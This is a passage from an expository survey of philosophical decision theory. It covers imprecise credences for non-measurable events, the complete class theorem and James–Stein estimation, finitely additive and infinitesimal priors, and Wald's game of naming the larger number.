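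Without the continuum hypothesis, the usual axioms may allow such a function. Li (2025) reviews the results in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?* Solovay proved that a countably additive extension of length to all sets is consistent with the usual axioms exactly when the existence of a certain very large infinite number is consistent with them. Such an extension would require infinitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the line, and Vitali's argument shows that it could not be fair. With a weaker axiom of choice, length itself may be defined for every set and still be fair. Savage's reason for allowing merely finitely additive probabilities therefore depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts.

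In 2021, the philosopher Daniel Hoek argued that every event has an objective chance and that the continuum hypothesis is therefore false. Li replies that this inference needs the axiom of choice, which no experiment supports.

### Two numbers instead of one

In *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances* (2022), Yoaav Isaacs, Alan Hájek and John Hawthorne keep the assumption that the spinner is fair but drop the requirement that a credence be a single number. They argue that an agent may have an *imprecise credence*, with a lower and an upper value, and suggest using inner measure for the lower value and outer measure for the upper. The credence that the lamp will light is then the whole interval from 0 to 1. Rotating a set around the rim changes neither value, so the proposal respects fairness, and it gives every set of points a lower and an upper value.

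They also argue that lacking a credence in $V$ causes trouble elsewhere. An agent that is certain that the lamp lights exactly when the pointer stops in $V$ cannot have a credence in the lamp's lighting without having the same credence in $V$. Even a small positive credence in such a connection would leave the agent without a credence in an ordinary lamp's lighting.

Another argument starts from the principle that credences should match known chances. If the lamp's chance of lighting has bounds of 0 and 1, an agent that follows this principle will have a credence with the same bounds.

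### Learning which spinner it is

Dorr tests this matching principle with a second, ordinary spinner, on which the blessed points form an arc covering a third of the rim. A fair coin decides which spinner the agent gets. The agent spins it 30 times, and the lamp lights 10 times, which is the most likely number for the ordinary spinner. Surely the agent should now be more confident that it has the ordinary one.

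With interval credences, it cannot be. The ordinary spinner produces the exact sequence of results with probability $q=2^{20}/3^{30}$, or about 5 in a billion. On the strange spinner, every sequence has a lower chance of 0 and an upper chance of 1. The agent's credence that it has the ordinary spinner therefore has the bounds

$$\frac{q}{q+1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{q}{q+0}=1.$$

One spin reduces the lower value of the agent's probability that the spinner is ordinary from 1/2 to 1/4 if the lamp lights and to 2/5 if it doesn't. After 30 spins the lower value is about 5 in a billion, and no results could have raised it above 1/2. An agent that started out 99.99999 percent sure that the spinner was ordinary would end up with a lower value of about 0.05.

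Dorr argues this would be disastrous for science. Physicists think a free neutron has about an even chance of decaying within 611 seconds. If they gave any credence to the hypothesis that this chance has bounds of 0 and 1, no amount of data could make them more confident in a definite figure.

Defenders could treat the spins as independent, with the same unknown chance each time. That assumption reduces the upper chance of "on, then off" from 1 to 1/4. But if the lamp lights 10 times in 29 spins, a chance of 10/29 fits the results slightly better than 1/3, so the lower credence in the ordinary spinner still falls, to about 0.498. Dorr adds that God could provide a different strange spinner for each spin, which would remove the reason for assuming a constant chance.

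Another reply is that the agent should *act* as if it had become more confident. Dorr objects that scientists want to find out what the world is like, and that there is no obvious rule that would require this pretence but forbid others.

Dorr's own principle requires only that credences lie within the bounds, so a precise credence is permissible. For example, an agent might treat all possible lighting frequencies for the strange lamp as equally likely. The observed sequence then has a probability of about 1 in a billion given the strange spinner, and the agent's credence in the ordinary one rises from 0.5 to about 0.83.

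Li objects that the intuition behind Dorr's case comes from the law of large numbers, which does not apply to non-measurable events. The objection is a fair warning that the set-up does not determine how likely the strange lamp is to produce the sequence, but the precise agent gets that probability from its prior, as Bayesians do for many other hypotheses.

### Four pieces of a sphere

If we give up countable additivity, the spinner can have a symmetric probability, but a device that picks a random point on a sphere still cannot. Raphael Robinson proved in 1947 that one can divide the surface of a sphere into four pieces $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ such that one rotation turns $B$ into $B\cup C\cup D$ and another turns $C$ into $A\cup B\cup C$. His result is related to the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two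 balls of the original size.

Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (2024), use the four pieces to challenge the assumption that rotating a set never changes how probable it is:

1. By symmetry, $B$ is as probable as $B\cup C\cup D$.
2. Adding $A$ to both should preserve the tie. So $A\cup B$ is as probable as the whole sphere, and the rest, $C\cup D$, is as probable as the empty set.
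3. By symmetry, $C$ is also as probable as $A\cup B\cup C$. Adding $D$ to both makes $C\cup D$ as probable as the whole sphere.
4. The empty set is therefore as probable as the whole sphere.

The argument uses no numbers, so replacing numbers with intervals does not answer it. With inner and outer measure as the bounds, $B$ and $B\cup C\cup D$ both have the interval from 0 to 1. Adding $A$ to each gives $A\cup B$, which still has that interval, and the whole sphere, which has probability 1. The intervals avoid the contradiction only by violating the rule used in step 2.

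Thong had proved a similar result for a random point in a cube. If Isaacs and his co-authors apply their intervals to every set of points, their comparisons must violate either that rule or *transitivity* (if $X$ is at most as probable as $Y$, and $Y$ as $Z$, then $X$ is at most as probable as $Z$). An agent with a set of probability functions satisfies both principles if it counts one event as at least as probable as another when every function in the set agrees. But Isaacs and his co-authors write that their imprecise credences are "nothing like sets of precise probabilities".

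Goodsell and Nebel give up symmetry. They point out that someone who rejects the rule in step 2 no longer needs intervals, because outer measure alone gives every set a single number that rotation does not change. They also compare a prize on $B$ with the same prize on $B\cup C\cup D$, which pays whenever the first does and also pays on $C\cup D$. If symmetry makes the two equally good, the agent must treat $C\cup D$ as negligible. The same comparison between $C$ and $A\cup B\cup C$ makes $A\cup B$ negligible, so the agent must treat the whole space as negligible.

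A weaker principle, *invariance*, requires only that rotating two sets together never changes which is more probable. It is compatible with the rule in step 2 and gives a better argument for imprecision, because under standard assumptions it implies that some pairs of sets are not comparable. But it conflicts with ordinary judgments about what is likely. If someone paints 999 of 1,000 equal segments of the sphere red, the point will probably land on red. Goodsell and Nebel deduce from this, using plausible principles about "likely", that $B$ is more probable than the unpainted segment. But $B$ has infinitely many non-overlapping rotations, and by invariance a thousand of them would together be more probable than the whole sphere.

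They therefore prefer precise but asymmetric probabilities, although they find this situation "extremely surprising and strange". Dorr offers a reason to tolerate the asymmetry. The case for symmetry is most persuasive when the propositions are equally simple, and "the pointer stops on a blessed point" is simpler than "it stops exactly 17 9/44 degrees clockwise from a blessed point".

### Whether an agent can ignore these sets

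Li defends the standard practice of leaving non-measurable sets without a credence. Real instruments only locate the pointer within an interval, and even an agent that could measure its position exactly could not tell whether it was in $V$, because the axiom of choice does not specify which points $V$ contains. Li also argues that probability and statistics need only a weaker form of the axiom, so non-measurable sets are a by-product of one mathematical tool among several.

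Li proves that, for the lamp connected to $V$, no fair probability function can assign probabilities to both "the lamp lights" and "the lamp lights exactly when the pointer stops in $V$". Isaacs and his co-authors see the lack of a credence that the lamp lights as the problem. Li would instead exclude the second proposition, since nobody has shown that it deserves a credence.

This is good advice for anyone who works with real instruments, but it is less convincing for Dorr's agent. God has told that agent how the lamp is connected to the pointer, so it can see from the lamp whether the pointer is on a blessed point. Li can reply that nobody could verify such a connection by experiment, but the summary is about ideal agents, which are supposed to cope with any evidence. Li's arguments support a narrower summary, that an ideal agent can have a credence in every proposition that measurement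 could test.

### Regular probabilities and the Banach–Tarski paradox

Rejecting the axiom of choice does not help an agent that wants *regular* probabilities, which make every possible event more probable than an impossible one. Pruss's *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities* motivates regularity with the example of a dart thrown at a target. The dart seems more likely to hit the exact centre than 0 is to equal 1, although the standard theory gives both probability 0.

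A regular probability for every set of points between 0 and 1 would rank all these sets by size. A set would never rank below one of its subsets, and adding a non-empty set to a non-overlapping set that is no larger would always produce a strictly larger set. Pruss (2013) proved, without any version of the axiom of choice, that if such a ranking exists, so does the Banach–Tarski decomposition. An agent with regular credences in all these sets therefore cannot also have credences in every region of a solid ball that stay the same when the region moves. Pruss concludes that standard Bayesianism fails, because he thinks it requires that the ranking exists and that the decomposition does not. An agent escapes this argument if it gives some possible events probability 0.

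Regularity conflicts with fairness even on the spinner. Suppose we start at any point and repeatedly turn by a fixed irrational fraction of a circle, marking the starting point and each point reached. Turning the marked set by one step gives the same set without its starting point. Fairness requires the two sets to be equally probable, but regularity requires the smaller one to be less probable. Both sets are countable and measurable, and the construction does not use the axiom of choice. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) describes such a set as a "junior relative" of the Banach–Tarski paradox and shows that regular, symmetric probabilities exist exactly when the symmetries allow no paradox of this kind.

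### What to bet on the lamp

A ticket pays 1 dollar if Dorr's lamp lights. An agent with a precise credence, which Savage, Dorr, and Goodsell and Nebel all allow, picks, say, 0.4 and buys the ticket for anything under 40 cents. It cannot explain why it did not pick 0.6, but Dorr thinks ordinary inductive reasoning is just as arbitrary. For an agent whose credence is the interval from 0 to 1, no price between 0 and 1 dollar is clearly good or bad. Under a cautious rule, it should not buy at any positive price, while under a permissive rule it may buy or decline at any of these prices. Li's agent has no credence about the blessed points, so it cannot use expected utility to decide whether to bet on them.

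Pruss (2019) describes a harder choice. Someone spins the pointer and puts 3 dollars in envelope A if it stops in a set whose probability has bounds of 0 and 1, and in envelope B otherwise. Each envelope costs 1 dollar, so buying both guarantees a profit of 1 dollar. An agent with a precise credence $p$ that the pointer stops in the set values envelope A at $3p-1$ dollars after its cost and envelope B at $2-3p$ dollars. This agent buys both if $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise buys only the one more likely to contain the money. Li's agent can at least see that buying both is better than buying neither.

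With the interval credence, each envelope could be worth anything from minus 1 dollar to 2 dollars. A cautious agent buys both if someone offers them together, but if the offers come one at a time, it refuses each and misses a guaranteed profit. If it knows that the second offer is coming, it can avoid this loss by planning for both together. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) describes the general objection, made by Adam Elga, Roger White and Dorr, that no plausible rule connects imprecise credences to action.

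Such planning does not solve the problem of the two spinners. Suppose the ticket pays 1 dollar if the agent has the ordinary spinner. Before the first spin, every agent described here would pay up to 50 cents for it. After 30 spins with 10 lights, the precise agent that treated all frequencies as equally likely would pay up to 83 cents. The cautious agent with interval credences would pay less than a millionth of a cent, even though 10 lights is the number one would expect from the ordinary spinner.

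## Whether every undominated policy is Bayesian

An agent with imprecise credences, or with no credence at all in some events, departs from the Bayesian model. According to a well-known argument, some other policy dominates an agent's policy unless the agent acts as if it maximized expected utility under some prior. The argument relies on the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

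Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the theorem as a better foundation for Bayesian decision theory than Dutch books. Dutch books concern hypothetical bets, whereas the theorem shows that another policy would serve the agent better in the problem it actually faces. Demski proves only the finite case and warns that with unbounded sets "the justification for Bayesianism in particular is weaker".

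### The finite theorem

In Wald's set-up, each state $\theta$ determines the probabilities of the data. The agent sees the data and takes an action, and the state and the action determine the agent's loss. A policy $\delta$ assigns an action, possibly chosen at random, to each possible set of data. Its *risk* $r(\theta,\delta)$ is the agent's expected loss under that policy when the state is $\theta$.

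One policy dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Statisticians call an undominated policy *admissible*. A policy is *Bayes* for a prior if no other policy has a lower expected risk under that prior.

Suppose there are $k$ states and $\delta_0$ is admissible. The following argument finds a prior for which $\delta_0$ is Bayes:

1. Represent each policy by a point whose $k$ coordinates are its risks in the $k$ states, and let $S$ be the set of these points. The agent can choose between two policies at random, so $S$ contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In other words, $S$ is convex.
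2. Let $Q$ be the set of points whose coordinates are all lower than those of $\delta_0$. $Q$ is also convex, and it has no point in common with $S$, because a policy at such a point would dominate $\delta_0$.
3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary (a line if $k=2$, a plane if $k=3$) separates the two sets. So there are weights $w_1,\ldots,w_k$, not all zero, with $\sum_i w_i q_i\le\sum_i w_i s_i$ for every $q$ in $Q$ and $s$ in $S$.
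4. No weight is negative. $Q$ contains points with arbitrarily low values of any coordinate, so a negative weight would make the left side arbitrarily large. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a prior.
5. Points of $Q$ come arbitrarily close to the point for $\delta_0$. The expected risk of $\delta_0$ under this prior is therefore no higher than that of any other policy.

Conversely, a policy that is Bayes for a prior with positive probability on every state is admissible, since any policy that dominated it would have lower expected risk under that prior.

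The proof needs randomization. In one of Demski's examples, three actions have utilities of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. Neither of the other actions dominates the first, but the first doesn't maximize expected utility under any prior. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two gives an expected utility of 5.5 in each world, which dominates the first action.

The proof also assumes that each state assigns probabilities to the data, which is awkward in an argument for using probabilities. Demski responds by making measurement error part of the state, so that "the temperature is 0 and the thermometer reads 1" is one state. But if every combination of temperature and reading is a state, the theorem rules out very little. An agent that reports 50 degrees whenever the thermometer reads 20 is undominated, because it is exactly right in one of the states. It is also Bayesian,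 with a prior under which the thermometer is certain to be 30 degrees too low whenever it reads 20. The theorem rules out more when the agent knows how accurate its thermometer is, as in the example that follows.

### Measuring several quantities at once

Suppose an agent measures $d$ unrelated quantities $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_d$, which could be any real numbers. Each measurement $x_i$ has an independent, normally distributed error with variance 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of the agent's estimates. The usual estimator uses each $x_i$ as the estimate of $\theta_i$, so its risk is $d$ in every state.

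No ordinary prior makes this policy Bayes. Under squared error, a Bayesian reports the posterior mean. If $m(x)$ is the probability density that the prior implies for the measurements, the posterior mean is

$$\mathbb E[\theta\mid x]=x+\nabla\ln m(x).$$

This equals $x$ for every measurement $x$ only if $m$ is constant, so the agent would have to expect its measurements to be uniformly distributed over an infinite space. Countable additivity rules this out, just as it rules out a fair lottery on the whole numbers.

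Some Bayesians come very close, however. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $t$ for each quantity, the Bayes policy multiplies every measurement by $t/(1+t)$ and has expected loss $dt/(1+t)$. The usual estimator's excess over this minimum is

$$d-\frac{dt}{1+t}=\frac{d}{1+t},$$

which tends to zero as $t$ grows. It follows that no rival can improve on the usual estimator by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in every state. Such a rival's expected loss would be at most $d-\varepsilon$ under every prior, and for large $t$ this is below the minimum. Statisticians call a policy *extended admissible* when no rival improves on it by a fixed positive amount everywhere.

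Admissibility is a stronger property, because it also excludes improvements that are confined to some states or that fade towards zero. With one quantity, the same calculation proves that the usual estimator is admissible. Since risk varies continuously with the state, a rival that dominated the usual estimator would be better by at least some amount $\eta$ throughout some interval of length $\ell$. For large $t$, the prior probability of that interval is about $0.4\,\ell/\sqrt t$, so the rival's expected loss would be lower by at least $0.4\,\eta\,\ell/\sqrt t$. But no policy can lower the usual estimator's expected loss by more than $1/(1+t)$, which is smaller than $0.4\,\eta\,\ell/\sqrt t$ once $t$ is large enough, so no such rival exists.

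With $d$ quantities, the probability of a fixed region shrinks like $t^{-d/2}$, while the excess still shrinks like $1/t$. For $d=2$ the rates are equal and the argument is inconclusive. For $d \ge 3$ the probability shrinks faster, so the argument no longer rules out a rival.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, proved that the usual estimator is admissible for two quantities and that a rival does exist for three or more. He thanked two colleagues for helping to "break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible". James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rival, now called the James–Stein estimator:

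$$\delta_{JS}(x)=\Big(1-\frac{d-2}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x,\qquad r(\theta,\delta_{JS})=d-(d-2)^2\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{d-2+2K}\Big].$$

Here $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared measurements, and $K$ is a Poisson random variable with mean $\|\theta\|^2/2$. With ten quantities that are all 0, $K$ is always 0 and the risk is 2, compared with 10 for the usual estimator. If each quantity is 1, the risk is about 6.2, and if each is 10, it is about 9.94. The improvement is always positive but can be arbitrarily small, so the usual estimator is still extended admissible.

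Stein gives an informal reason why the correction helps. On average, $\|x\|^2$ exceeds $\|\theta\|^2$ by $d$, so when there are many quantities, the measured point almost certainly lies further from the origin than the true one. Any other point could replace the origin, as long as the agent chooses it before seeing the data.

The correction reduces the total expected error, but it can make individual estimates much worse. Suppose one of a hundred quantities is 10 and the rest are 0. The correction roughly halves every measurement, which reduces the expected total squared error from 100 to about 50. About 25 of that 50 comes from the one large quantity, whose expected squared error would be 1 without the correction.

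James and Stein report that several people suspected the unbounded loss of causing the result. They answer that the usual estimator is still dominated under a class of loss functions that grow more slowly than squared error, and add that the errors need not be normal. Their own estimator is also inadmissible. When $\|x\|^2$ is less than $d-2$, for example, it reverses the sign of every measurement, and reporting zeros would be better. Brown and Zhao, in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, say that estimators of this kind are now a basic tool for data with many dimensions.

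The cases $d=1$ and $d=2$ are counterexamples to the claim that every undominated policy is Bayesian. The usual estimator is not Bayes for any ordinary prior in these cases, but no other policy would serve the agent better in Demski's sense. With one quantity, the usual estimator guarantees an expected squared error, or risk, of 1 wherever the truth lies. A Bayesian with an ordinary prior cannot keep its risk at or below 1 everywhere. If it did, its risk would have to be exactly 1 everywhere, because it cannot dominate the usual estimator. The average of the two estimates would then have a lower risk than either and would dominate the usual estimator, which is also impossible. For example, a Bayesian with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 100 has a risk of about 99 if the true value is 1,000. It can reply that a value 100 standard deviations from its prior mean is not worth guarding against.

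### Limits of Bayesian policies

One repair replaces "Bayes" with "a limit of Bayes policies". The usual estimator qualifies, since $t/(1+t)$ tends to 1 as $t$ grows. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) reviews theorems of this kind. In one version, every admissible policy is a limit of Bayes policies if the data have positive densities and the loss is strictly convex and tends to infinity as the action does.

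But the limit can be dominated. When there are ten quantities to estimate, the same sequence of priors also leads to the usual estimator, so an agent that accepts every such limit may use a policy that is worse than James–Stein in every state.

Many statisticians skip the sequence and use an *improper prior*, which has infinite total weight, such as ordinary length on the whole line. The formula for the posterior often still works and yields the usual estimator. But improper priors can lead to policies that are not even extended admissible. Duanmu and Roy give the example of estimating a standard deviation from $n$ normal measurements with an unknown mean. The estimator from a standard improper prior divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$ before taking the square root. Under the loss they consider, dividing by $n-1$ is better by the same positive amount in every state (about 0.19 for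 two measurements).

### Finitely additive priors

A prior that is only finitely additive can be uniform over the whole real line, giving every bounded interval probability zero. In 1978 David Heath and William Sudderth proved that when losses are bounded and the agent can randomize, a policy is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes for some finitely additive prior. In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (2019), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues assume only that losses have a lower bound, and they also allow the agent's randomizations to be finitely additive. They prove that every admissible policy is then Bayes, and that the admissible policies form a *complete class*, which means that every policy outside the class is dominated by some policy in it.

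With countably additive randomization, the admissible policies may not form a complete class, even with only two states. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, an agent forecasts the probabilities of an event and its complement. Its loss is the squared error of each forecast, plus a penalty of 0.5 for each forecast on the wrong side of 1/2. If it forecasts just over 1/2 for the event, its loss is about 0.5 if the event happens and about 1.5 if it doesn't. If it forecasts just under 1/2, these losses are swapped. An agent that forecasts just over 1/2 with probability 3/4, and just under otherwise, has an expected loss of about 0.75 if the event happens and 1.25 if it doesn't. It can always do better by moving its forecasts closer to 1/2 and slightly adjusting the probability of each, but at 1/2 itself the penalties change abruptly. Each of these policies is therefore dominated by another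 that is itself dominated, and no admissible policy dominates any of them. Finitely additive randomization supplies the missing admissible policy, because it can be certain to produce a forecast above 1/2 but within any given distance of it.

This repair preserves much of Demski's argument. Schervish and colleagues show that if an agent's policy has bounded risk and is not Bayes for any finitely additive prior, the agent can switch to another policy that is better by a fixed amount in every state.

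The agent also faces the problems of the fair lottery, and its policy can now be Bayes and still be dominated. For example, the usual estimator is extended admissible in every dimension, so it is Bayes for some finitely additive prior even when there are ten quantities to estimate. An agent with that prior is indifferent between the usual estimator and James–Stein, although James–Stein has lower risk in every state.

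Some finitely additive priors have no Bayes policy. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an interval within that range. Its loss is a tenth of the length the interval leaves uncovered, plus a penalty of at least 1 if the interval contains the state. Its prior gives probability 1 to every interval from 0 to $b$, however small $b$ is. Choosing the interval from $1/n$ to 1 has an expected loss of $0.1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, but no policy achieves zero.

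The theorem also covers only policies the agent chooses before it sees the data. With finitely additive probabilities, expected loss can depend on whether one averages over the data or the states first, and Schervish and colleagues do not calculate posteriors. So their result does not show that an agent that conditions on its data and then picks the best action would arrive at the same policy.

### Infinitesimal weights

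The third repair keeps the usual rules of probability but allows infinitesimal and infinite numbers in the prior. Duanmu and Roy prove that a policy with finite risk is extended admissible exactly when its expected loss under some such prior is within an infinitesimal of the lowest that any ordinary policy achieves. Their theorem holds for any states, data and loss, provided the agent can randomize. For the usual estimator, a normal prior with infinite variance $t$ is enough, because its expected loss then exceeds the lowest by $d/(1+t)$, which is infinitesimal.

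*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser 2021) shows that a policy is admissible exactly when it minimizes expected loss among ordinary policies under some prior of this kind that gives every ordinary state a positive weight, possibly infinitesimal. Such a policy is admissible because any policy that dominated it would do better in some ordinary state, and so would have a lower expected loss by at least an infinitesimal amount. The proof of the converse uses *hyperfinite* sets, which are infinite but obey the same formal rules as finite ones. One such set contains all the ordinary states and another contains all the ordinary policies, so the finite theorem applies to them and supplies the prior.

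Duanmu and colleagues use the method to prove that the Graybill–Deal estimator is admissible within a class of unbiased estimators. This estimator combines two sets of measurements of the same quantity when the accuracy of each set is unknown.

They object to calling these priors weakened, since they are full probability functions in a larger number system. But the theorem compares the policy only with ordinary policies. When the prior has infinite variance $t$, multiplying the measurements by $t/(1+t)$ is still slightly better than reporting them unchanged, but the comparison excludes that policy. The theorem also gives no method for writing down a suitable prior. *Nonstandard analysis and statistical decision theory* (Schrittesser, 2022) constructs the larger number system from an ultrafilter, a kind of set-theoretic object that mathematicians usually obtain from the axiom of choice.

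An agent whose credences are real numbers cannot hold such a prior. Duanmu and Roy show that rounding each weight to the nearest real number gives a finitely additive prior. An agent with that prior may be indifferent between a policy and one that dominates it.

### When the simple claim is true

Duanmu and Roy also show that ordinary priors are enough in a large class of infinite problems. If the state space is compact and every policy's risk varies continuously with the state, a policy is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes for a countably additive prior. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. For example, if the agent knows that a single quantity lies between −100 and 100 inclusive, every undominated estimator is Bayes. The usual estimator is no longer a counterexample, because it can be improved by replacing any report outside the range with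 the nearest endpoint.

The proof starts with a prior that has infinitesimal weights. In a compact space, every nonstandard state lies infinitely close to an ordinary one, so one can move its weight there. Because the risks are continuous, this changes them by at most an infinitesimal. On the whole real line, the weight may lie infinitely far from every ordinary state, so this step can fail.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose an agent knows that a coin's chance of heads is positive, though it may be arbitrarily small. The agent sees one toss and estimates the chance, with squared error as the loss. Always answering 0 has risk $p^2$ when the chance is $p$, and no other policy dominates it:

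- When $p$ is tiny, the toss almost always lands tails, so a rival must also answer 0 after tails.
- If the rival answers $a$ after heads, then $(p-a)^2$ can be at most $p^2$. This means that $a$ is at most $2p$ for every positive $p$, and so $a$ is 0 too.

But a Bayesian with an ordinary prior never answers 0 after a toss result it considered possible, because its posterior mean is positive. The set of possible chances is not compact, because it excludes 0. Duanmu and Roy add a state, labelled 0, in which the coin always lands heads. The state space is then compact, but the risk is discontinuous, and the policy is still undominated without being Bayes. If the coin's chance of heads could actually be 0, the policy would be Bayes for a prior that puts all its probability on that value.

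## A zero-sum game with no value

An agent that wants to limit its worst-case loss can treat the choice of state as an opponent's move. When the opponent is real and gains whatever the agent loses, the game is usually said to have a value and an optimal mixed strategy for each side. The forum post *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* starts from this result and argues that a player should expect a rational opponent to have accurate beliefs about the player's strategy, and should therefore choose the strategy that does best against the most damaging reply. But in one simple infinite game, every ordinary strategy is equally bad by this standard.

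### Von Neumann's theorem

John von Neumann proved the finite result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Suppose player 1 receives $u(i,j)$ from player 2 when they make moves $i$ and $j$. If both have finitely many moves, then

$$\max_p\min_q\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,u(i,j)\;=\;\min_q\max_p\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,u(i,j),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the players' mixed strategies. The left side is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest to which player 2 can hold player 1.

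The value is not always obvious. Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 wins 3 dollars if both coins show heads and 1 dollar if both show tails, and loses 2 dollars if they differ. If player 2 shows heads with probability 3/8, player 1 loses 12.5 cents a round on average with either move. Player 1 can keep the average loss from being larger by also showing heads with probability 3/8, so the value is −1/8.

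The separation argument behind the complete class theorem also proves the minimax theorem. Each mixed strategy of player 1 is a point whose coordinates are its average payoffs against player 2's moves. If $v$ is the most player 1 can guarantee, a flat boundary separates these points from those whose coordinates are all above $v$. The weights that define this boundary form a mixed strategy for player 2 that keeps player 1's average payoff at or below $v$.

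If player 2 has infinitely many moves and payoffs are bounded, a boundary still exists, but its weights may be only finitely additive, in which case they are not a mixed strategy in the ordinary sense.

### Naming the larger number

Wald published the standard example in 1945. Two players each write down a whole number, and whoever has the larger number wins a dollar from the other. If the numbers are equal, nobody pays.

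Let $p$ be any countably additive strategy for player 2. The probability of a number from 1 to $N$ tends to 1 as $N$ grows, so for any $\varepsilon>0$ some $N$ makes it at least $1-\varepsilon$. If player 1 names $N+1$, player 1 wins with at least that probability, and the average payoff is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=1-2\varepsilon.$$

For example, if player 2 names $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, player 1 can name 11 and win 1,023 times in 1,024. Player 2 does no better by choosing uniformly from the first trillion numbers, since player 1 can then name a trillion and one and always win.

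The same argument works with the players exchanged, so

$$\sup_p\inf_q u(p,q)=-1,\qquad \inf_q\sup_p u(p,q)=+1.$$

Neither player can guarantee anything better than losing a dollar. The game also has no approximate equilibrium, because for any pair of strategies, at least one player has an average payoff of 0 or less and could raise it to nearly 1 by changing strategy.

The game has a value if the numbers are capped. If neither player may go above $K$, both should name $K$, and the value is 0 however large $K$ is. But if one player has a higher cap than the other, that player can always win by naming it. The capped games therefore do not determine a value for the uncapped game.

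An agent that maximizes expected utility can find a number that it thinks is almost sure to win, given any ordinary probability distribution for the opponent's number. Its opponent can do the same. By contrast, two agents that care only about guarantees would each pay almost a dollar not to play, although the game only transfers one dollar between them.

### Which choice to average first

A finitely additive strategy is called *diffuse* if it gives every finite set of numbers probability 0, as de Finetti's fair lottery does. A diffuse strategy wins against any particular number with probability 1.

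The difficulty comes when both players use diffuse strategies, say $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If we fix player 2's number $n$ and average over player 1's number $m$ first, player 1 is certain to have the larger number. If we fix $m$ and average over $n$ first, player 2 is. The two calculations give

$$\int\!\Big(\int u(m,n)\,d\mu_1(m)\Big)d\mu_2(n)=+1,\qquad \int\!\Big(\int u(m,n)\,d\mu_2(n)\Big)d\mu_1(m)=-1.$$

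For bounded, measurable payoffs and countably additive strategies, Fubini's theorem says that the order in which the players' choices are averaged doesn't affect the expected payoff. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) show in *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies* that without countable additivity, the advantage goes to the player whose choice is averaged first. They connect this to the failure of conglomerability. Player 1 is certain to win given any number player 2 might name, but certain to lose given any number player 1 might name, so no overall probability of winning can agree with both.

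In *Zero-sum games with charges*, Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017) explain why the players' independence does not determine player 1's probability of winning. Independence requires only that the event "player 1's number is in $A$ and player 2's is in $B$" has probability $\mu_1(A)\,\mu_2(B)$. If player 1 wins for every such pair of numbers, then $B$ is finite, because each number in $A$ is larger than every number in $B$, and so the event has probability 0. If player 1 loses for every such pair, then $A$ is finite and the event again has probability 0. Independence therefore allows player 1's probability of winning to be anything from 0 to 1, much as the spinner's fairness did for the lamp.

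One response is to fix the order of integration. David Heath and William Sudderth proved in 1972 that every zero-sum game with bounded payoffs then has a value. For Wald's game, this value is +1 or −1, depending on the order. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies*, objects that "a game which is naturally symmetric turns out to be asymmetric".

### Rules for setting the payoff

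Kadane and colleagues restore the symmetry by taking a weighted average of the two orders. With equal weights, Wald's game has value 0. They prove a minimax theorem for such averages under a condition on the distances between strategies.

Averaging the two orders gives a single winning probability, but independence can allow others. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, player 1 wins with an odd number if it is at least as large as player 2's, and with an even number if it is at most as large. Suppose both use diffuse strategies and player 1's number is equally likely to be odd or even. If we average over player 1's number first, it is always the larger, so player 1 wins when it is odd. If we average over player 2's number first, player 1's is always the smaller, so player 1 wins when it is even. Both orders, and any average of them, give a winning probability of 1/2. But independence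 also allows a joint distribution in which player 1's number is larger whenever it is odd and smaller whenever it is even, so that player 1 always wins, and another in which player 1 always loses.

Flesch and his co-authors therefore consider all the joint distributions that independence allows. A *pessimistic* player values each pair of strategies by the worst of these distributions, and an *optimistic* player by the best. They prove that the following amounts are equal in every zero-sum game with bounded payoffs:

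- the most that player 1 can guarantee as a pessimist;
- the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 as an optimist;
- the value of the game when player 2's choice is averaged first.

If each player has a countable infinity of moves, these also equal the most that player 1 can guarantee with ordinary strategies. A pessimist in Wald's game can therefore still guarantee only −1. The game has a value if one player is a pessimist and the other an optimist, but that value is the payoff the optimist hopes for. If both are optimists, each can expect to win a dollar from the other.

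A game may have no value even when the players share a rule for calculating payoffs. Using the axiom of choice, Flesch and colleagues rank all strategies so that every strategy has some diffuse strategy above it. The players agree to average first over the choice of whoever has the higher-ranked strategy. Either player can then answer any strategy of the other with a higher-ranked diffuse strategy that wins with certainty, so the game has no value, and choosing a strategy is itself like trying to name the larger number.

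Finitely additive strategies are more helpful when a game has a value that no ordinary strategy achieves. In another of their examples, player 1 hides at a whole number and player 2 searches one number. Player 1 gets 1 if player 2 searches elsewhere and 0 otherwise. Hiding at random among the first 1,000 numbers works at least 99.9 percent of the time, and larger ranges bring this as close to 100 percent as player 1 likes, so the value is 1. But any ordinary strategy gives some number positive probability, and player 2 can search there, so no ordinary strategy guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1.

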